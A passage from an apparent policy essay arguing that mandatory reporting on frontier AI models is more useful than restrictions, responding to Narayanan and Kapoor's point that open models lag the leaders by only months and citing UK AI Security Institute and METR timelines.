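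In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute as a follow-up to their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. They consider this a decisive weakness of attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands. Restrictions on the leading companies therefore gain little time, and Narayanan and Kapoor would rather put the effort into helping hospitals, schools and power grids defend themselves.

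This objection applies less to reporting duties than to restrictions. If open models follow the leading ones, a report on a leading model also forecasts what anyone will soon be able to download. The UK AI Security Institute's comparison of hacking abilities put open models four to seven months behind. But METR's finding about Anthropic took 113 days to reach the public. A warning that slow would leave about 9 to 100 days to prepare, so faster reporting would make a large difference.

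The forecast fails if a developer outside the system takes the lead. Governments would then have to rely on testing the models it releases and on intelligence about those it doesn't. Kulveit and colleagues also worry that countries that limit AI's influence could lose out economically to those that don't. Reporting costs a company far less than a limit on what it can build, so a government can require reporting without waiting for every other country to agree.
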